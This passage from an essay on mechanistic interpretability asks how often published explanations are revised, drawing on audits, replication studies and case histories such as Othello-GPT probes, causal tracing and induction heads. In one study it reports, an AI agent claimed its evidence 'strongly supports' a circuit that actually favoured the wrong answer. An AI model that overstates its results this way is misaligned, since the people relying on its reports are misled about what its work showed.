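The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues want reverse engineering to continue as "one bet among several", and say they would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked. A circuit analysis that found a hidden trigger after prompting and probes had failed would be a clear example. Participants in the 2023 debate proposed similar demonstrations, such as using an explanation taken from a large model to give a small one most of the large model's advantage on a task. One sceptic said it would be among the field's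 best results so far if researchers could explain a model's refusals well enough to write innocent-looking prompts that it would refuse.

Gao's case would weaken if simple repairs kept working across several generations of very different models, if each new model had to be explained from scratch, or if scores on the strictest tests stayed at zero while scores on less strict tests improved.

For those who want a threshold, results on randomly chosen parts of the network would be the deciding evidence. The commenter who proposed the 90 per cent standard said that even reasonable performance on such parts would mean the field was much closer to success, however much labour it took. The threshold would matter less if researchers could show that a dangerous ability depends on a small part of the network that they already understand. To show this, they would have to remove that part and find that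 the ability disappeared and did not easily return with further training.

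## How often published explanations have been revised

No study appears to have followed a representative sample of mechanistic explanations to see how many were later revised, so nobody knows how likely a published explanation is to hold up. The nearest evidence comes from audits of how papers report their claims, attempts to repeat experiments, and the histories of a few well-known cases.

### What audits have counted

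Lin and Liu examined whether papers test their claims in a way that could have shown them to be false. By their count, none of the ten papers they chose fully did so, but three did so partly by checking how sensitive the results were. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as enough to support a causal claim, and three more did the same with caveats. The other two distinguished validation from causal support, and both were about the failures of validation methods.

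One person coded the ten papers in the audit, and did so strictly. The coder gave the indirect object paper no credit for running a test that its explanation could have failed, although Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test in 2022 and reported large gaps. The coder also recorded that they patched 10 attention heads, whereas their circuit has 26.

For the additional thirty papers, two coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section on assumptions in any of them, but an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has one. The coders agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu say they cannot tell from their samples how common the problem is. An unstated assumption can also be true, so these counts do not measure how many of the explanations are wrong.

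### Running the experiments again

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects together with their code. Human researchers wrote ten of them. AI agents produced the other twenty, of which ten tried to repeat known results and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. An AI evaluator worked through a checklist three times for each project, and a project passed a check only if it passed all three times.

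| Projects | Number | Checks passed | Projects that reported uncertainty in their main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 10 | 78.9% | 60% |
| AI agents repeating known results | 10 | 75.0% | 0% |
| AI agents on open questions | 10 | 75.7% | 0% |

Over 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility. That figure overstates the problem, because one of the checks is for redundant code, which does not make an explanation false. The evaluator and the human judges also agreed on that check less than half the time.

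Other failures were more serious. Among the human-written projects, one on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another included a notebook that would not open. In one AI-generated project, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" its circuit for the indirect object task, although the circuit's logit difference was −4.2 per cent of the model's, which means it favoured the wrong name on average. Another agent calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so.

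The evaluator found 51 problems that the human judges missed, and missed 20 that they found. The judges, three of the study's authors, used the same checklist and also had to reproduce the results, which took them more than three hours for the average human-written project. So people overlook problems even when they work with the code. Reading alone is probably worse, because the evaluator's agreement with the judges fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent without the code or the ability to run it.

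Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave AI agents the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had them design and run their own experiments. Human experts gave the best system between 83 and 92 per cent for its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. An agent could score well even if its result differed from the paper's, as long as it gave a plausible reason for the difference, so the scores do not show how many of the 16 claims held.

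More direct evidence may come from Second Look Research, a project that repeats published AI safety and interpretability work and releases the code. It recruited fellows for the summer of 2026, according to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*. It plans to rerun some experiments whenever a new model comes out. Its researchers choose which papers to repeat, so even a complete set of results would not give a revision rate for the whole field.

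A survey of published papers would miss many revisions because many corrections never become papers. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that failed replications and small counterexamples often appear only in forum posts, chat servers or private messages. They propose a public platform where researchers could attach such results to a claim at any time and trace which other claims depend on it.

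### Othello-GPT: the same network with different labels

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check whether it had memorised the games, they trained a second model without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

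They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, misclassified at least 20 per cent of tiles. Linear probes misclassified 27 to 29 per cent in an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. A nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer, had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent.

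To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the nonlinear probe's output indicated a different disc on one tile. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

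Eleven months later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) examined the same trained weights with different labels. The new labels marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
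| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The first labels fail because a disc's colour depends on two facts together:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| The disc is mine | Black | White |
| The disc is yours | White | Black |

If the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, the same stored value means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe gives each activation a fixed weight, so it cannot switch between the two meanings. A nonlinear probe can, by combining the stored value with whose turn it is. The network's record of the board was linear, but labelling the discs by colour had made it look nonlinear.

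Nanda and colleagues could also change the board by adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This left 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier, more complicated method. The original intervention was therefore good evidence that the network used the board, but it could not show that the nonlinear probe had found the simplest description.

They say that their results do not contradict the first paper. This is fair for its main claim, that the network tracks the board, but the results do contradict its claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear. The linear result has held up so far. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies in every layer, and a linear probe worked even on a one-layer version of the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including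 GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

How the network works out the board is less clear. Nanda and colleagues used the weights to explain one part, how it distinguishes empty tiles from filled ones. Each move names a tile, and first-layer attention heads pass the names of played tiles to later positions in a form almost opposite to the "empty" direction. A probe applied after those heads could make the distinction correctly 98.9 per cent of the time.

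They also found a limit to their account. If the network always used the board to find legal moves, it should compute the whole board correctly in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the moves correctly first, and did so more often as the board filled up. Near the end, most empty tiles may be legal moves, so a simpler method could be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves correctly in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average. The network may therefore use more than one method at once.

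In July 2024, the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* described evidence that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. One such rule might be that if I have just played on A4, B4 was yours and C4 is mine, then B4 is now mine. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only these rules, but they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm. Neither of the first two papers had said how the network computes the whole board, so the report did not overturn an earlier claim. But it does change what "the network has a model of the board" suggests, because a collection of local rules can fail in positions the rules don't cover, whereas a single algorithm would work in every position.

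### Where a language model keeps a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues asked which parts of a model hold a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
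3. Restore one saved activation and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Meng and colleagues studied about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and found that MLPs had their largest effects in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They proposed that these MLPs retrieve facts about the subject, and that the facts correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations".

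They then tested the proposal by rewriting facts. They treated one weight matrix W in a middle MLP as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers k that identifies the subject retrieves a value W·k. To make the subject retrieve a new value v, they replaced the matrix with

new W = W + (v − W·k)·uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀ·k = 1. Multiplying the new matrix by k then gives W·k + (v − W·k), which is v. They chose u so that the change would disturb other subjects as little as possible. After an edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris, the model also gave suitable answers to differently worded questions. This looked like strong support, because they had found a location by one method and then used it successfully for something else.

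In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact work best in the layers where causal tracing finds the largest effect, as they should if tracing shows where the model stores the fact. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the size of the tracing effect was almost unrelated to how well an edit worked. The choice of layer strongly predicted an edit's success, and adding the tracing result for the fact barely improved the prediction. The researchers could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little effect.

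They also tried several variants of the editing task and found that tracing results were related to editing success in one of them. In that variant, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject, which is close to what causal tracing measures. Even in that variant, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

Causal tracing and editing therefore test different things. Tracing shows which activations can carry enough information to restore an answer. An edit pushes the model towards a new answer by adding something to its activations, and it can work at a layer that contributed little to the old answer. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are one possible explanation.

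The 2023 result removes much of the support that successful editing seemed to give to claims about where a model stores a fact. If edits also work where the fact does not seem to be, a successful edit is weak evidence that the researcher has found the right place. The result does not refute the finding that restoring middle-layer MLP outputs brings back the answer.

### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

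Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, were the subject of a much larger claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions later in a text, measured as

loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

A more negative number means the model gains more from the extra text. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads "might constitute the mechanism for the majority" of in-context learning in large transformers, and called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

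The evidence was stronger for small models than for large ones. In more than 30 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, induction heads appeared during the same short period of training in which in-context learning improved abruptly. When the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement shifted to match. Ablating the induction heads removed most of the in-context learning in small attention-only models, but the evidence for the largest models was only correlational.

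A rival explanation came from work on function vectors. Todd and colleagues found that when a prompt gives examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, the outputs of a few attention heads combine into a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), using 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing the function vector heads reduced the models' accuracy on tasks with examples much more than removing the induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Some heads scored highly on both measures, which could have made induction heads look more important than they were. When Yin and Steinhardt removed only the induction heads that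 were not also function vector heads, accuracy fell very little.

They also found that many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Induction might therefore help a model learn the function vector mechanism, even if it matters less afterwards. This would explain why in-context learning improves just as induction heads appear, without requiring them to be its main cause in a finished model.

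The two papers measure different things, however. Copying a repeated surname lowers the loss late in a long text, but it does not help a model produce the opposite of a new word. The 2025 result is strong evidence against the popular reading of the 2022 claim, that induction heads are how large models learn tasks from examples, but weaker evidence against the claim as Olsson and colleagues defined it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the extent of induction heads' role is still under debate.

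Some narrower claims in this area have held up better. Induction heads rely on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. Trott looked for these earlier heads in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random starting points for each size. They appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95 per cent of the variation in how their attention developed. Their positions in the network varied more. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they did with the information.

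### The cases side by side

The table covers the main explanations of particular networks and behaviours from the earlier sections, and the three histories above. Text in quotation marks is in the researchers' own words. I have split a paper's claim into two where its parts had different outcomes.

| Claim | Date | Evidence at the time | Re-tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves | 2020–21 | Weights, hand-built copy | 2024 | Upheld, with more detectors found |
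| An induction head uses a record of the previous token to find what to copy | 2021 | Weights, attention patterns | 2022 | Narrowed |
| Induction heads "might constitute the mechanism for the majority" of in-context learning | 2022 | Ablation in small models, correlations in large ones | 2025 | Disputed |
| Facts are "localized, directly-editable computations" | 2022 | Patching, successful edits | 2023 | Narrowed |
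| Othello-GPT represents the board | 2022 | Probes, interventions | 2023, 2025 | Upheld |
| That representation is "nonlinear in an essential way" | 2022 | Failure of linear probes | 2023 | Replaced by a linear account |
| 26 heads in GPT-2 small identify the indirect object | 2022 | Patching, ablation, some weights | 2024, 2026 | Narrowed |
| One linear attention layer learns a step of gradient descent | 2022 | Matching weights and errors | 2023 | Upheld |
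| Language models learn from prompts in a similar way | 2022 | Results from small models | 2023 | Disputed |
| A network adds numbers using a few waves (part of "fully reverse engineer") | 2023 | Weights, ablation, fitted formulas | 2023–25 | Upheld |
| Its attention heads do much of the multiplying | 2023 | Fitted formulas | 2025 | Mechanism replaced, at least as a general account |
| Networks add using either a Clock or a Pizza | 2023 | Measures of the logits | 2025 | Disputed |
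| Networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices | 2023 | Weights, ablation, fitted formulas | 2024 | Narrowed to part of a combined account |
| They test cosets instead ("completely reverse engineer") | 2024 | Weights, interventions | 2024 | Narrowed to part of a combined account |
| One attention head picks out the largest of four numbers | 2024 | Weights, compact proofs | No | – |
| A circuit of 12 nodes closes strings in a weight-sparse model | 2025 | Ablation, weights | 2026 | Narrowed, since wording changes the circuit |
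| A two-neuron network finds the smaller of two numbers by comparing them | 2026 | Weights, predicted error rate | No | – |
| A network multiplies by adding logarithms | 2026 | Waves in weights and neurons | No | – |

### Why the table does not give a rate

Researchers re-tested 15 claims, and 11 were narrowed, replaced or disputed. This fraction is not a reliable estimate of the share of all published explanations that need revision.

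Researchers mostly re-examine famous results, particularly ones with public code and small models. The indirect object circuit has had at least half a dozen further studies, while most circuits have had none. The table also includes several cases because they show how a test can mislead, so revisions are more common in it than in the literature. However, a claim that nobody has checked counts as unrevised even if it is wrong, and researchers have had only months to check the claims from 2026.

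The count also depends on how papers are divided into claims. Three papers have two rows each, one for a part that held and one for a part that did not. Counting each of these papers as a single claim would raise the share that needed revision from 73 per cent to 92 per cent (11 of 12).

Some revisions have been improvements. The linear account of Othello-GPT made the network easier to control, and the combined account of the permutation networks explained results that had puzzled both earlier teams. Lan and colleagues use the permutation case as an example of ambiguity that would be unacceptable in medicine or finance. That is reasonable if someone has to rely on an explanation today, but in this case researchers also found a better explanation within two years.

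To estimate reliably how often published explanations are revised, researchers would need to sample claims at random from a given year, decide in advance what counts as a revision, and put equal effort into checking each claim, whether or not it is famous. They would also have to report the claims that held up, which they have little incentive to do.

### What kind of evidence came before a revision

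Six of the 11 revised claims had support from an intervention such as ablation or patching, as did two of the four that held up. The use of an intervention is therefore a poor guide to whether a claim lasted. Looking at which conclusions went beyond the evidence is more useful, and a few patterns recur.

Both claims that were extended from small models to large language models are now in dispute. In each case, the causal evidence or the matching weights came from the small models, and the claims about those models have held up much better than the extensions.

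The claim that the Othello model represents the board nonlinearly rested on the failure of linear probes, but the probes succeeded with a different set of labels. Similarly, earlier researchers found no small set of frequencies for modular multiplication, but Nguyen found one after reordering the numbers. Failing to find a simple pattern is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

In other cases, researchers took a successful intervention as evidence for one mechanism when others could have produced the same result. Editing facts worked even in layers that tracing had not identified, and interventions that seemed to support the coset explanation gave the same results in a network without cosets. Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) combines three common kinds of evidence about attention heads: ablating the head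 harms the task, a linear probe can read the relevant information, and reversing the ablation restores the behaviour. Together, these results did not show that the head performs a computation that researchers can transfer to another prompt. The transfer test did recover known function vectors, so it can detect such a computation when there is one.

Explanations supported by evidence from weights were also revised, including those of the permutation networks and modular addition. Most of what the original researchers had read directly remained valid, and the later changes concerned steps they had inferred from fitted formulas or left open.

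Most of these revisions came about because researchers tried different labels, edited other layers or ran the same intervention on a control network. Few came from repeating an experiment and getting a different result. Rerunning the original linear probes on Othello-GPT would have given the same poor accuracy, and the fact edits would have worked again. Replication projects can catch missing code and faulty calculations, but they will miss errors of this sort unless they also test a rival explanation.
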